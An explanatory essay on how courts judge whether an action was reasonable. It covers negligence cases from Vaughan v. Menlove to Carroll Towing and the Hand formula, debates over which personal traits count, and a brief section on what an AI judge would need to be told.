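# Judging whether an action was reasonable in its circumstances

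## What it means to call an action reasonable

To call an action reasonable is to judge it by its circumstances: what the person could know, what else they could have done, which norms applied and what others were entitled to expect. Courts make this judgement daily, especially in negligence cases, where someone who failed to take reasonable care may have to pay for the harm they caused. Outside the courts, people make it about drivers, doctors, babysitters and one another.

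A supermarket assistant sees a puddle of milk in an aisle and goes on stacking shelves. Ten minutes later, a customer slips on it and breaks his wrist. Was it reasonable to leave the milk there? Almost everyone will say no, but it is easy to answer one of several related questions by mistake.

If the customer had stepped over the puddle, his wrist would be fine, but the assistant's action would have been the same, and just as careless. Likewise, bad luck doesn't make a careful shop careless. In *Ortega v. Kmart Corp* (2001), a case about a shopper who slipped on milk and tore ligaments in his knee, the California Supreme Court stressed that a shop which inspects its premises in a reasonable manner has not breached its duty, even if a customer gets hurt. The injury matters to the lawsuit because a customer who sues for negligence has to prove that he was harmed and that the carelessness caused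 the harm.

Whether the action was reasonable is also a separate question from whether the assistant has a good character. She may be the most conscientious person in the shop and still act unreasonably on a bad morning. Mopping up a spill is reasonable even if her idle colleague does it only because the spill blocks his trolley.

It is harder to distinguish excused actions from reasonable ones. If the assistant had been up all night with a sick child and saw the milk without taking it in, her manager might well forgive her, but forgiving her implies that she did something wrong. An assistant who left the milk because a customer had collapsed in the next aisle needs no excuse, because leaving it was the right thing to do. Negligence law rarely accepts excuses like the tired parent's. Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 401. Basic Standard of Care* (2024), one of the state's official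 jury instructions, directs jurors to decide how "a reasonably careful person" would have acted in the defendant's situation. Lawyers call this imagined figure the reasonable person, and they call the standard objective because it does not drop for a defendant who was less able or less careful than most.

### Rules and standards

Lawmakers could tell shops how to deal with spills by writing a rule, such as "inspect every aisle every fifteen minutes", which fixes in advance what the law requires. Or they could write a standard, such as "take reasonable care to keep the floor safe", which leaves that to judgement in each case.

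The legal economist Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards only by whether their content is set before people act or afterwards by a court. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, gives the example of water pollution. Legislators can list the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply, or they can forbid the release of "hazardous substances" and let a court decide after a release whether the substance was hazardous. The list takes more work to draw up, but the open wording takes more work to use, because everyone who handles chemicals has to guess how a court would rule and the court has to decide each case that reaches it. People are also more likely to comply when they can easily find out what the law demands. A rule should therefore be worth the extra work of drafting it when similar situations come up often.

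The best-known explanation of why the law has no rulebook for care comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Hart argued that people who make rules cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so have not decided what they want done about the ones they did not foresee. A rule that no vehicle may enter the park settles the case of a car but not that of a child's electric toy car, because nobody has yet weighed the child's pleasure against the quiet of the park. Such cases are marginal for most rules, but they arise everywhere in questions of care. Stopping, looking and listening before a road or a railway usually does no harm, but it may do a great deal if a passenger is bleeding to death on the way to hospital. Hart contrasts care with killing, where a rule works well because hardly any circumstance changes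 people's view of the act, and the exceptions, such as self-defence, are few enough to list. A rule also works where the main thing is that everybody does the same, as with which side of the road to drive on.

American judges once tried to set a fixed rule for taking care at railway crossings, and it worked badly. In 1927, in *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman*, the U.S. Supreme Court remarked that a driver who cannot otherwise be sure whether a train is near must stop and get out of his vehicle. Seven years later, the Court considered that remark in the case of John Pokora, an ice dealer in Springfield, Illinois. Pokora had stopped his truck and looked up the line, but parked box cars blocked his view of the main track. He listened, heard nothing, and drove on, and a passenger train hit him. The lower courts ruled against him because he had not got out to look.

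In *Pokora v. Wabash Railway* (1934), Justice Cardozo, writing for the Court, considered what Pokora would have gained by getting out to look. A train at thirty miles an hour covers a quarter of a mile in thirty seconds, so a track that was empty when he looked might not be empty by the time he had climbed back in and driven forward. If he left the truck on the side track, the box cars might roll into it. If he left it at the kerb, he would have further to walk and his look would be even less useful. Getting out to look makes sense at an open, level crossing, but at this one it was useless or dangerous. The Court limited the earlier remark and held that a jury should decide whether Pokora had been careful enough.

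In *Ortega*, the California Supreme Court likewise declined to set a fixed number of minutes within which a supermarket must find a spill. It repeated an older ruling that the time allowed varies with the circumstances. In one of the cases it relied on, a clerk took a twenty-minute coffee break and left nobody to watch her department, where a customer then slipped on a spool of thread. The jury had to decide whether twenty minutes was too long.

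A rule requiring a fixed number of inspections would not account for how well they were done. In *Stennett v Dunnes Stores (Bangor) Ltd* (2014), an Enniskillen case in the High Court of Justice in Northern Ireland, a man had slipped on spilt sugar, and the shop produced a log showing four inspections every hour. Under a rule of one inspection every fifteen minutes, the shop would have won. But the checkout supervisor did these inspections by standing at the tills and looking down aisles that could be 20 to 25 yards long, often with customers and trolleys in the way. The judge, who ruled against the shop, thought it "only too easy" to miss a spill like that. He also gave little weight to the shop's general instruction that staff should keep an eye out, since it depended on somebody happening to come across the hazard.

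Standards have drawbacks too. As Hart conceded, people must conform to a standard before anyone has spelled it out, and may learn what it required only when a court rules afterward. Nor does using a standard ensure that every circumstance is considered. Kaplow notes that in an ordinary negligence dispute over a modest sum, nobody commissions numerous expert studies, and the judge does not spend weeks on every possibility. A tax code, which consists entirely of rules, often draws far finer distinctions than a jury would. Anyone applying a standard therefore has to know which circumstances to look for.

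### What a judge has to settle

Official lists of these circumstances exist, but none is presented as complete. Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1001. Basic Duty of Care* (2025), the instruction for people who own or occupy property, begins with the property's location and how likely it was that someone would come onto it as the injured person did. It later lists the likelihood of harm, its probable seriousness, and whether the defendant knew or should have known of the danger. The council's general instructions on negligence, listed by title on Justia's *Negligence* page, include separate ones on children, people with a physical disability, custom (what people in the same position usually do), and reliance on the good conduct of others. In the law on people who act on someone else's behalf, another circumstance is what that other person, the principal, had permitted them to do.

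Together these give a judge seven things to settle. The table starts with the assistant who saw the milk and left it for ten minutes, which was unreasonable. It then changes one circumstance at a time so that leaving the milk becomes reasonable.

| What the judge must settle | A change that reverses the verdict |
|---|---|
| What the agent knew or should have found out | The carton burst just after she had checked the aisle, and none of the staff had seen the milk. |
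| The alternatives open to the agent | She was alone in the shop with a customer who had collapsed. |
| The stakes, and who bore them | The milk lay in a locked storeroom where nobody but she would walk that morning. |
| The agent's role and abilities | The person who saw the milk and did nothing was a five-year-old out shopping with his father. |
| The norms and customs of the setting | The puddle was water in a fish market, where stallholders hose the floor all day and buyers come in boots. |
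| What others had been led to expect | A colleague had taped off both ends of the aisle and put up a sign that it was closed. |
| What the agent was authorised to do | The manager had forbidden her to deal with spills and had taken charge of this one himself. |

In the last row, the manager's conduct is still open to question. A verdict of "reasonable" always applies to a particular party's action, so the assistant can have acted reasonably even if the manager, or the company that trained them both, did not.

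The verdict can also change back. In the first row, no one on the staff had seen the milk. If nobody had walked the aisle for two hours, the shop still did not know about the spill, but it should have. This was the deciding issue in *Ortega*. Kmart's former manager testified that an employee usually walked the aisle every 15 to 30 minutes. He also admitted that the milk could have been there for two hours and that management did not know whether anyone had inspected the aisle that day. Ortega could not show how long the milk had been there. The judges held that the jury could infer from the lack of a reasonable inspection that it had been there long enough for a careful shop to find it, and they upheld an award of $47,200.

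Kmart objected that this made a shop pay for carelessness that may have caused nothing, since the milk might have spilled moments before the fall. That is a fair point about causation, and the court gave only a limited reply, that jurors may draw the inference but don't have to, and that a shop can protect itself by inspecting. But the objection doesn't show that Kmart had been careful, because a shop that cannot say whether anyone looked at the floor that day has a poor system no matter when the milk spilled.

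Facts of this kind are often missing, and the verdict may then depend on who has to supply them. The Californian judges left the burden of proof on the customer but let him use the inference to meet it. In *Ward v Tesco Stores*, an English appeal reported in 1976, a shopper in Liverpool had slipped on yoghurt, and there was no evidence of when the floor had last been brushed. The majority held that the shop had to offer some explanation to show that the accident had not come from a lack of care. The High Court of Justice in Northern Ireland quoted the majority at length in the sugar case. The scope of the ruling is disputed. Deka Chambers' *Ward v Tesco Stores revisited* (2023), a note by a set of London barristers, stresses the case's particular facts, including that some 30 to 35 staff were on duty, and argues that it lays down no principle for every slip in every shop.

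A judge may demand more care when the risk is greater. According to the Californian judges, a self-service grocery has to inspect more often than other shops because it invites customers to pick up goods and put them back, and customers drop things. But there is a limit to the care a judge may demand. In *Laverton v Kiapasha (T/A Takeaway Supreme)* (2002), the English Court of Appeal rejected a customer's claim against a takeaway because requiring more than the shop had done would be "a counsel of perfection" and close to making it liable for any accident at all.

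Pokora had reason to expect a warning from any approaching train, and this counted in his favour. Illinois law required every train to ring a bell or sound a whistle from eighty rods (about 400 metres) before a crossing until the engine reached it. Pokora listened and heard neither. Cardozo thought that a reasonable traveller could take some assurance from that silence at a busy crossing in the middle of a city. Without the legal duty to sound a warning, the silence would have been much weaker evidence that no train was coming, and driving on would have been harder to defend.

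### What people do, or what they should do

There is an old dispute about whether "reasonable" care means the care people ordinarily take or the care they should take. Cardozo leaned toward the first view when he wrote that standards of prudent conduct "are taken over from the facts of life", and he counted it in Pokora's favor that drivers hardly ever get out to look. Hart took the second view, describing the standard's aim as securing precautions that avert substantial harm without too great a sacrifice of other interests. A whole trade can fall short of that. If every supermarket in town leaves spilled milk on the floor for half an hour, that delay is reasonable on the first view, but on the second all the supermarkets can be careless. Courts mostly treat custom as evidence and decide for themselves what is reasonable, which leaves the dispute open. Surveys of how people use the word are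 also relevant to it.

Each of the ten cases below is about one or two of the seven items. The first, which an English court decided in 1837 after a haystack caught fire, is about the agent's abilities.

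## The haystack fire of 1837: which traits of the person count

In the summer of 1835, a man named Menlove had a haystack near the edge of his land in Shropshire. Badly stacked hay ferments and can catch fire on its own. People who saw the stack argued about whether it would, and they warned him for five weeks. When advised to take it down, he said "he would chance it". He had insured his own stock. He did cut a chimney through the hay, which may have made matters worse. The stack burst into flames, and the fire spread to his barn and stables and then destroyed two cottages belonging to a man named Vaughan.

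Vaughan sued, and the trial judge told the jury that Menlove should have acted with the caution of a prudent man in the same circumstances. The jury found against him. In January 1837, in *Vaughan v. Menlove*, his lawyers argued for a new trial. They said the jury should have considered only whether Menlove had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgement. If he had, they argued, he should not have to pay for "the misfortune of not possessing the highest order of intelligence".

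The plea was stronger than it sounds, because English courts had recently moved towards a test of honesty for people who bought bills of exchange (written promises or orders to pay, which traders passed from hand to hand). Menlove's lawyer could quote the trial judge, Justice Patteson, who had said in one of those cases that he never could understand the prudent-man test. If honesty was enough for a trader, it was arguably enough for a man stacking hay on his own land, who had promised nobody any particular degree of care.

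### Why his own best judgement was not enough

Chief Justice Tindal thought that Menlove's test would draw "so vague a line as to afford no rule at all", because people's judgement varies as much as the length of their feet. He also relied on the old principle that people must not use their property in ways that injure anyone else's. He denied that the prudent man standard was too obscure for a jury to apply, since courts had long used it in cases about borrowed goods. Under that standard, a borrower who left the stable door open had to pay if thieves took the horse.

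The complaint about vagueness does not settle the matter by itself, since "prudent" is vague too. But jurors can use shared experience to decide what a prudent person would do about a smoking haystack, and that experience would not help them work out how good Menlove's judgement was. The argument about property is stronger. Vaughan had no control over the haystack, so if Menlove's duty had been only to use his best judgement, the safety of the cottages would have depended on how clever Menlove was.

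Together these reasons lead to the objective standard, under which it doesn't matter whether Menlove was trying his best. Many lawyers trace the idea of the reasonable person to this case, but Tindal claimed only to be applying a standard courts had always used.

Menlove might well have lost under his own test, because someone who says he will chance it knows there is a risk. Justice Vaughan, who shared the claimant's surname, thought that Menlove obviously had his insurance in mind. The test would also be hard for a jury to apply, because after a fire, a man who knowingly risked his neighbour's cottages will say the same thing as a man who honestly thought the hay was safe.

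### The exceptions

Courts do adjust the standard for some traits, most clearly childhood. In 1957, Barry Watson, aged twelve, threw a sharpened piece of metal at a post. It glanced off and hit nine-year-old Susan McHale in the eye. She sued him in the High Court of Australia (*McHale v. Watson*) and lost. The English Court of Appeal recounts in *Orchard v Lee* that the Australian judges were divided, but the majority compared the boy with a reasonable child of twelve, not a reasonable man. The English judges added that a thirteen-year-old playing in a playground is not liable merely because he can foresee that somebody might get hurt in some way.

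For very young children, some courts prefer a fixed rule. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers that publishes influential summaries of American law called Restatements, describes a case in which a four-year-old threw a rubber toy at his babysitter and blinded her in one eye. In 2016, the Supreme Court of Utah adopted the institute's rule that a child under five cannot be negligent. Under this rule, courts don't have to hold a trial to decide how a reasonable four-year-old would have acted.

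Courts also make allowance for physical disability. They don't expect a blind man to see a hole in the pavement, but they do expect him to consider his blindness when deciding how to walk and what to attempt, so he may cross a road with a stick but not drive a van.

Professional skill usually raises the standard. Gardner, in *The Many Faces of the Reasonable Person*, describes how courts turn the reasonable person into a reasonable electrician or neurosurgeon when the work calls for one. The standard depends on the job someone takes on, even if it isn't their trade. Gardner quotes a 1958 English case, *Wells v Cooper*, about a householder who had done a small carpentry repair at home. The judges thought it reasonable for him to do the work himself, but they expected the skill of a reasonably competent carpenter. They added that some work is so specialised and dangerous that an ordinary householder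 would be careless to attempt it.

Lawyers often list sudden emergencies alongside these exceptions, but an emergency is a feature of the situation, not the person. The judges in Menlove's case relied on an older decision about a man whose fire had spread from his field. He had to pay for the damage, but he could have defended himself by proving that a sudden storm had come up which he could not stop. The standard in an emergency is still that of a prudent person, but one with very little time to think, whereas Menlove had five weeks.

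Courts are much less willing to adjust the standard for low intelligence, inexperience or mental illness. Menlove's plea failed and would fail today. Under *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), English courts expect a learner on her first lesson to drive as well as a qualified driver. In the United States, many courts follow the Restatement's rule of disregarding an adult's mental or emotional disability when deciding whether conduct was negligent.

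Gardner gives a logical reason for the last of these. Some people are sometimes incapable of being reasonable. If a court gives the reasonable person the same incapacity, it compares these people with an unreasonable reasonable person, which makes no sense. English judges had this problem in murder cases where the defendant claimed to have been provoked, and they faced the prospect of the "reasonable psychopath".

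But this only shows that courts cannot help such people by redefining the reasonable person. Courts could still exempt them from liability altogether, as Utah does with four-year-olds. Logic doesn't settle whether someone acting under a delusion should pay for the damage he causes, because that is a question about who should bear the loss.

### Is there one principle behind the list?

Courts might allow for a trait because the person cannot help it, because it is easy to prove, or because others can see it and guard against it. None of these explanations fits every row of this table.

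| Trait | Do courts adjust the standard? | Can the person help it? | Is it easy to prove? | Can others see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood | Yes, usually downwards | No | Yes | Yes |
| Blindness | Yes, to allow for what he cannot see | No | Yes | Often |
| Professional skill | Yes, upwards | Yes | Usually | Often |
| Low intelligence | No | No | Not reliably | Rarely |
| A learner driver's inexperience | No | Only by not driving | Yes | Yes, if the car carries learner plates |
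| Mental illness | In many courts, no | No | Sometimes | Sometimes |

If courts excused whatever people cannot help, Menlove's plea would have been much stronger. Ease of proof is a better explanation, and it is close to Tindal's own reasoning, but it doesn't explain the learner driver's case, since nobody disputes her inexperience. Visibility doesn't explain her case either, because the man hurt in *Nettleship* was the friend teaching her to drive, and he knew how inexperienced she was.

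A more promising but still incomplete explanation is that people must make up for their own weaknesses where they can. A blind man can use a stick, a learner can stay off the road until someone competent is in control, and a man with poor judgement can listen to people with better judgement, as Menlove could have done for five weeks. But courts also hold people liable who were too ill or too slow to realise that they needed help. In those cases the judges are protecting the victim by holding the defendant to a standard he could not meet.

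The list seems to be a compromise between fairness to the person who acted and security for everybody else, and it depends heavily on what a court can find out. Criminal courts have done no better at deciding which traits count. In *Defining the Reasonable Person in the Criminal Law*, Vitiello (2010) examined four classic self-defence cases and found no consistent view of which of the defendant's characteristics the reasonable person should share. He concluded that leaving the matter to the courts may be the best anyone can hope for.

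### Whose idea of ordinary?

A court that compares a boy with an ordinary twelve-year-old has to decide what ordinary twelve-year-olds are like. The legal scholar Mayo Moran argues that judges rely on their own notions of normal behaviour, and treat people unequally as a result. In a passage that Gardner quotes from her book *Rethinking the Reasonable Person* (2003), she says that courts often excuse boys who knew they were doing something dangerous, on the ground that a boy may reasonably give in to temptation. She says that courts routinely reject this excuse from girls at play, even when they did something much less dangerous.

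*McHale v Watson* supports the point about boys. Justice Kitto, one of the majority, thought that other people must accept the risk that boys of twelve will behave like boys of twelve. Perhaps they do, but Susan McHale bore the consequences of the judges' view of a normal boyhood.

Judges can extend the same allowance to girls, as they did in *Mullin v Richards*, an English case reported in 1998. A ruler broke while two schoolgirls were playing, and one of them was sued over the other's injury. According to CaseMine, a legal database, the judges asked what a reasonable fifteen-year-old schoolgirl would have foreseen, and the girl who was sued won her appeal. Moran's claim is about a pattern, so one such case does not refute it.

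Gardner accepts the evidence of bias but places the fault with the people who apply the standard. On his account, the reasonable person is a device by which lawmakers pass a question to a judge or jury, so the answer can only be as good as the people who give it. That seems right, but it doesn't help a girl whose judge thinks that girls should know better. Scottish Legal News' *Reasoning on the ‘reasonable person’*, a review of a book by the law professor Valentin Jeutner, reports his advice to anyone applying the standard: "the reasonable person is not you." The warning is useful, but a judge who follows it still needs some basis for deciding what an ordinary child is like.

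Replacing the common standard with each person's own idea of what is careful would not help. A boy who sees nothing wrong with throwing darts would then count as careful enough, and so would Menlove if he sincerely believed his chimney would prevent a fire. People would be allowed to be as careless as they honestly are, but they would lose their protection against the carelessness of others.

Moran does not propose this. Her book's subtitle includes the phrase "reconstruction of the objective standard", and in *The Reasonable Person*, Moran (2010) says that the figure seems vital to the law's commitment to equality even as it appears to undermine it. The remedy has to lie in how judges fill in the figure's details. One simple check is to imagine that a twelve-year-old girl had the same dart and see whether the verdict changes.

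### How people build a reasonable person

Jurors also have to fill in the reasonable person's traits, usually with very little guidance. *How to make a reasonable person* (Wu, Zhang and Gerstenberg, 2026) examines which of a defendant's traits people keep and which they change when they imagine a reasonable person in the same situation.

The researchers wrote eleven stories in which someone's action led to harm. In one of them, Nadia, a 34-year-old software engineer with red hair, shoots her abusive husband after he comes home drunk and starts hitting her. Each story came with fifteen facts about the defendant: five demographic facts such as age and sex, five dispositions such as being timid or organised, and five things the defendant had done.

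In the first experiment, 150 Americans rated these facts. Fifty judged how relevant each fact was to the outcome, fifty judged how much control the defendant had over it, and fifty judged how normal it was. A second experiment, with 200 new participants in four groups of fifty, used these ratings to predict people's judgements about the defendants.

One group picked out the facts about the defendant that would also be true of a reasonable person in the defendant's position. They kept 59 per cent of the facts, spread fairly evenly over the three kinds. Normality mattered most for this group. Each extra point on the seven-point normality scale multiplied the odds of keeping a fact by about 3.7. A second group picked out what would be different, and changed only 6 per cent of the facts. Of those changes, 95 per cent were to things the defendant had done. This group was more likely to change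 a fact if it was abnormal and if the defendant could have controlled it. In Nadia's case, the most common change was that a reasonable person would have sought help after an earlier visit to the emergency room.

People therefore seem to start with the defendant and mentally correct the conduct that stands out. In Menlove's case, they would keep his land and hay the same and change only how he responded to the warnings, so they would not need to consider his intelligence.

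When a third group chose what they would change to prevent the harm, they also picked mostly actions, but whether the defendant had control over a fact made no clear difference. Wu and colleagues suggest that people accept that something outside a person's control led to the harm but are reluctant to hold it against the person. Courts are less forgiving when they apply the ordinary standard to someone with a serious mental illness.

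The last group rated whether particular standards, such as "a reasonable woman" for Nadia, were the right ones to use. A plain "reasonable person" averaged 68 out of 100. Standards that included a demographic fact averaged 55 and those that included a disposition averaged 52, but these ratings were sharply split, with many close to 0 or 100. Two jurors could hear the same instruction and disagree completely about whether Nadia's sex belongs in the comparison. The experiment does not show whether the split comes from differences between people or between the traits.

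The results also do not explain why courts count the traits they do. Participants favoured traits that were normal and relevant, but courts count blindness, which is unusual. The researchers wrote the stories and chose the facts, and they mixed negligence with self-defence and provocation, where courts ask different questions. All the participants were native English speakers living in the United States, and about three-quarters of those in the second experiment were white. Even a perfect account of how people imagine a reasonable person would not show that they are right to imagine him that way, which is what Moran disputes.

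### What a machine judge would need to be told

Some researchers have suggested that AI systems could help decide legal cases, and Wu and colleagues say that any system that sets standards of reasonableness should match human intuitions. Such a system would need the right facts about the person, which in a case like Menlove's are his age, any physical disability that affected what he could do, the kind of work he had taken on, how long he had to act and what warnings he had received. It would also have to apply the right court's law, because courts differ over mental illness and over the age below which a child cannot be negligent. And it would need an instruction not to lower the standard for poor judgement or inexperience, however sympathetic the story.

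Sex and race are harder to handle. Leaving them out of the description may cause the machine to miss something that matters, since participants rated Nadia's being a woman as far more relevant than her age or her job. But including them may lead it to apply a stereotype. Either way, a language model may lean towards the views of some groups more than others. Running the case twice, with only sex or race changed, would show whether that trait had affected the verdict, but somebody would still have to decide whether it should have.

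Even a full description of Menlove would not tell us how much trouble it would have been to take the haystack down. The judges hardly needed to consider this, because two cottages were at risk and he had five weeks to do the work. In closer cases, the amount of trouble can determine whether a precaution was worth taking.

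## The unattended barge: weighing risk against the cost of care

On the afternoon of 4 January 1944, six barges broke away from a pier in Manhattan and drifted down the Hudson. One of them, the *Anna C*, ran against a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole near the barge's bottom. The barge spilled its cargo of flour and sank. The crews of two tugs with pumps had come to help and could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak and tell them. The barge's attendant, or bargee, had gone ashore at five o'clock the day before and had been away for twenty-one hours.

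A tug had come to fetch another barge, and a deckhand and a harbour master adjusted the *Anna C*'s mooring lines so badly that they gave way and the barges went adrift. When the Conners company, which owned the *Anna C*, claimed for its loss, the companies behind the tug argued that Conners should bear part of the loss because the bargee had left her unattended. The trial judge disagreed, holding in *Conners Marine Co. v. Pennsylvania R. Co* (1946) that the bargee did not have to anticipate other people's negligence.

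Judge Learned Hand heard the appeal, *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), in the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. He considered the damage from the collision separately from the loss from the sinking. A bargee on board could not have prevented the collision, because the two men would have ignored any protest from him. But he could have gone below, found the hole and called the tugs, so his absence contributed to the sinking. If it was careless to leave the barge unattended, Conners would have to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

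Hand looked through earlier cases for a rule about absent bargees and found none. His own court had blamed a bargee who went ashore for breakfast when he must have known that dockers might cast off his lines. But it had excused another who was away for the night when a storm arose, because there was no sign of danger when he left. To explain why no single rule would do, Hand named three quantities: the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury if she does (L, for loss), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits the precautions is negligent if

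B < P × L

Multiplying the loss by its probability gives the expected loss, which is what the risk would cost on average if the owner ran it many times.

On these facts, the Second Circuit ruled against Conners. Crews were moving barges in and out all day in the wartime rush, and it was foreseeable that some would do it carelessly. The court held only that Conners should have had a bargee aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless the bargee had an excuse for being away. This bargee had made up his excuse. Hand left open whether anyone had to be aboard at night, since a bargee must be able to go ashore sometimes.

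### The formula with numbers in it

Hand did not put any figures into his formula, so the ones in this table are invented. P is the chance, on a given day or night, that the barge gets into trouble a bargee could have dealt with, and L is the damage he would have prevented.

| Circumstances | B | P | L | P × L | Is it negligent to leave her empty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet harbour, calm day | $10 | 1 in 5,000 | $25,000 | $5 | No |
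| Crowded harbour, barges moving all day | $10 | 1 in 500 | $25,000 | $50 | Yes |
| Quiet harbour, storm forecast | $10 | 1 in 250 | $25,000 | $100 | Yes |
| Crowded harbour at night, when few barges move and the owner would have to hire a second man | $30 | 1 in 2,500 | $25,000 | $10 | No |

The bargee does the same thing in the first two rows, and only the traffic around him differs. Much of the risk in the second row comes from other people's mistakes, and the two courts disagreed about how to treat that risk. The trial judge let the bargee assume that tug crews would do their work properly, while Hand counted their likely carelessness as part of the danger.

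The test must weigh the burden of a precaution against the loss that precaution would prevent, and Hand's wording is imprecise here. He defined P as the chance that the barge breaks away, though by his own account a bargee could not have prevented that. Weil, in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, more carefully compares the burden of the omitted precaution with the expected harm it would have prevented.

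Suppose that in the crowded harbour the expected loss with nobody aboard is $60 a day. One bargee costs $10 and reduces the loss to $10, saving $50. A second bargee costs another $10 but reduces the loss only to $6, saving $4. An owner who hires just one bargee has therefore taken reasonable care. Hiring both would pass the test if judged as a single precaution, because together they cost $20 and save $54, but $50 of that saving comes from the first bargee.

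The same mistake can also help a careless owner. If he prices a standby tug, a night watchman and two bargees at $200 a day, he can truthfully say that together they would cost more than the $60 at risk. That does not excuse him for failing to hire the first bargee. So a claimant has to name the specific precaution the defendant should have taken, and the court has to ask what difference it would have made.

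### The tugs without radios

A business can also defend itself by saying that nobody else in the trade takes the precaution. Hand had dealt with that defence fifteen years earlier. In March 1928, two tugs, the *Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were each towing three coal barges north from Virginia. Around midnight on the eighth, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have taken shelter. A gale rose the next day, and each tug lost its last barge off the coast of New Jersey.

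That evening, the weather bureau had broadcast a forecast of winds becoming "fresh to strong". Neither tug received it, because the only radios aboard were the masters' own and did not work. Only one company on that coast supplied its tugs with radios, and the rest left the matter to their crews.

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the Second Circuit still held the tugs liable. A reliable radio set cost little, and a tug towing half a mile of heavy barges has little power to manoeuvre once a gale begins. Hand accepted that reasonable prudence is usually the same as common prudence, but he said that common prudence is never its measure, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up new devices.

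Lawyers remember the case for that remark, but Hand did not strictly need it on these facts, since he also found that there was no custom about radios. Some tugs had them and some did not. He also relied heavily on what others in the trade had done. Four other tows had headed for the breakwater that afternoon, after their masters had picked up a milder morning forecast or followed another tug's example. Hand said that courts seldom get such good evidence of what impartial experts think.

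Custom is useful evidence because people in a trade know what a precaution costs and how often things go wrong. But they may have saved money for years at the expense of someone who had no say. Hand never dismissed custom altogether, and in the barge case he thought it might settle whether a bargee had to stay aboard at night.

Courts had not always been so willing to overrule a trade's customs. In *Must the Hand Formula Not Be Named?*, the legal scholar Keating (2015) describes an 1890 Pennsylvania decision, *Titus v. Bradford*, in which the judges treated the ordinary usage of the business as the test of negligence. They worried that juries would otherwise dictate how businesses should be run. This worry was sensible because a jury sees one accident and one cheap device that would have prevented it, while the business must consider every device it might buy. Keating treats the formula as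 a check on whether a customary level of care is good enough. He mentions a 1996 case in which New Jersey judges held that most blood banks had been negligent in the early 1980s because they had not screened adequately for HIV-infected blood. Outside the professions, American courts now treat custom only as evidence, although lay people gave custom more weight than cost in experiments by the legal scholar Christopher Jaeger.

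### The cricket ball

English judges took a different approach to small risks. On 9 August 1947, Bessie Stone was standing in the road outside her house in Cheetham Hill when a cricket ball hit her. A batsman had driven it nearly a hundred yards, over a fence whose top was about 17 feet above the pitch. The club had played there since about 1864, long before the road was built. Two people who had been members for more than thirty years said they had never seen a hit like it on that ground.

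She sued the club's committee and members. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled for the club. Lord Porter accepted that the club knew a ball could leave the ground, since balls had reached the road about six times in 38 years. But he thought an injury had to be not just foreseeable but probable enough for a reasonable man to anticipate it, or nobody could drive a car without risking liability. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *No liability for cricket ball injury* (2021), the English High Court reaffirmed the decision in November 2020 after a lower court had tried to distinguish it.

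The club would probably get the same verdict under the formula, but for a somewhat different reason. The formula compares the tiny expected loss with the price of a higher fence, whereas Lord Porter looked mainly at how likely an injury was. If extending the fence had cost almost nothing, the club might have been negligent under the formula.

Lord Reid, who also ruled for the club, departed further from the formula. He considered how likely the ball was to hit someone and how badly it might hurt them, but not how difficult it would be to prevent such an accident. He thought that if people could not play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all.

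Suppose, for example, that twenty balls reach the road each season, that one in fifty hits somebody, and that each hit does £3,000 of harm. The expected loss is £1,200 a year. Suppose also that no fence is high enough, so the only precaution is to close the ground, which is worth £2,000 a year to the club's members. Under the formula, the club can keep playing and owes nothing to the people it injures, roughly two every five years, whereas on Lord Reid's view it has to stop.

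His view is attractive when the people in the road get nothing from the game. It is harder to apply to driving, which creates a substantial risk to pedestrians even when people drive carefully, and which hardly anybody wants to ban. Lord Porter thought driving was different because a driver wants to avoid the accident, while a batsman wants to hit the ball out of the ground. That is true, but it doesn't tell us how much risk is too much. A judge who follows Lord Reid still has to decide how much risk is "substantial", and it is hard to see how to do that without considering what the activity is worth.

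### Who doubts the formula

Hand was one of the first people to doubt that anyone could calculate with the formula. In *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949), which Keating quotes, he wrote that of the three quantities only the cost of care can ever be estimated, and often not even that. He claimed only that the formula helps a court see which quantity decides the case. He had written in *Conway v. O'Brien* (1940) that any judgement about due care involves a "choice between incommensurables", meaning things with no common scale, and that the law leaves it to juries for that reason.

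The formula became famous through Richard Posner, a law professor and later a federal judge, who built an economic theory of negligence on it. The theory defines negligence as the failure to take precautions that cost less than they save. Zipursky, in *Sleight of hand*, argues that American negligence law does not define it this way. Judges across the country tell jurors to ask what an ordinarily careful person would have done, and say nothing about comparing costs. Zipursky also points to the many cases of inadvertence, such as a driver who lets his mind wander without having weighed the burden of paying attention and found it too high. Wright (2003), in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the 'Hand Formula'*, reports that neither Posner nor Frank Easterbrook, a like-minded colleague on the same court, managed to use the formula to settle the question of negligence in any case.

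Keating thinks that Zipursky goes too far in wanting to abandon the formula. He separates cases about a repeated, planned activity, such as towing barges along a coast, from cases about one person's lapse. Planners have time to compare precautions, so it is natural to ask them about risk and cost. In the haystack fire case, nobody doubted that Menlove should have stacked his hay differently. The dispute was over whether the law could demand this of a man with poor judgement, which the formula does not help to decide. Keating's division seems right, and it answers much of Zipursky's complaint about inadvertence, although a court may still have to ask whether a forgetful company should have had a system of reminders.

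The two scholars reject Posner's reading, mainly on grounds of fairness. In the economic version, due care means the precautions a rational person would take if she both paid for them and suffered the injuries. Someone who skips a $10 precaution against a $5 risk to her own property has made a sensible choice. But if she keeps the $10 and her neighbour runs the risk, her savings offset his injury only when the two are added together. Keating (1996), in *Reasonableness and Rationality in Negligence Theory*, argues that "reasonable" applies to dealings between free and equal people with different aims, and that economists have replaced it with "rational", which suits one person or a group with a common purpose.

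In most negligence cases, the cost of care and the risk of harm fall on different people. *Carroll Towing* hardly raised this problem because, as Zipursky points out, the carelessness at issue was the claimant's own. Conners, the barge's owner, would have paid to keep the bargee aboard and was claiming for damage to the barge, so the cost and the risk fell mostly on one company.

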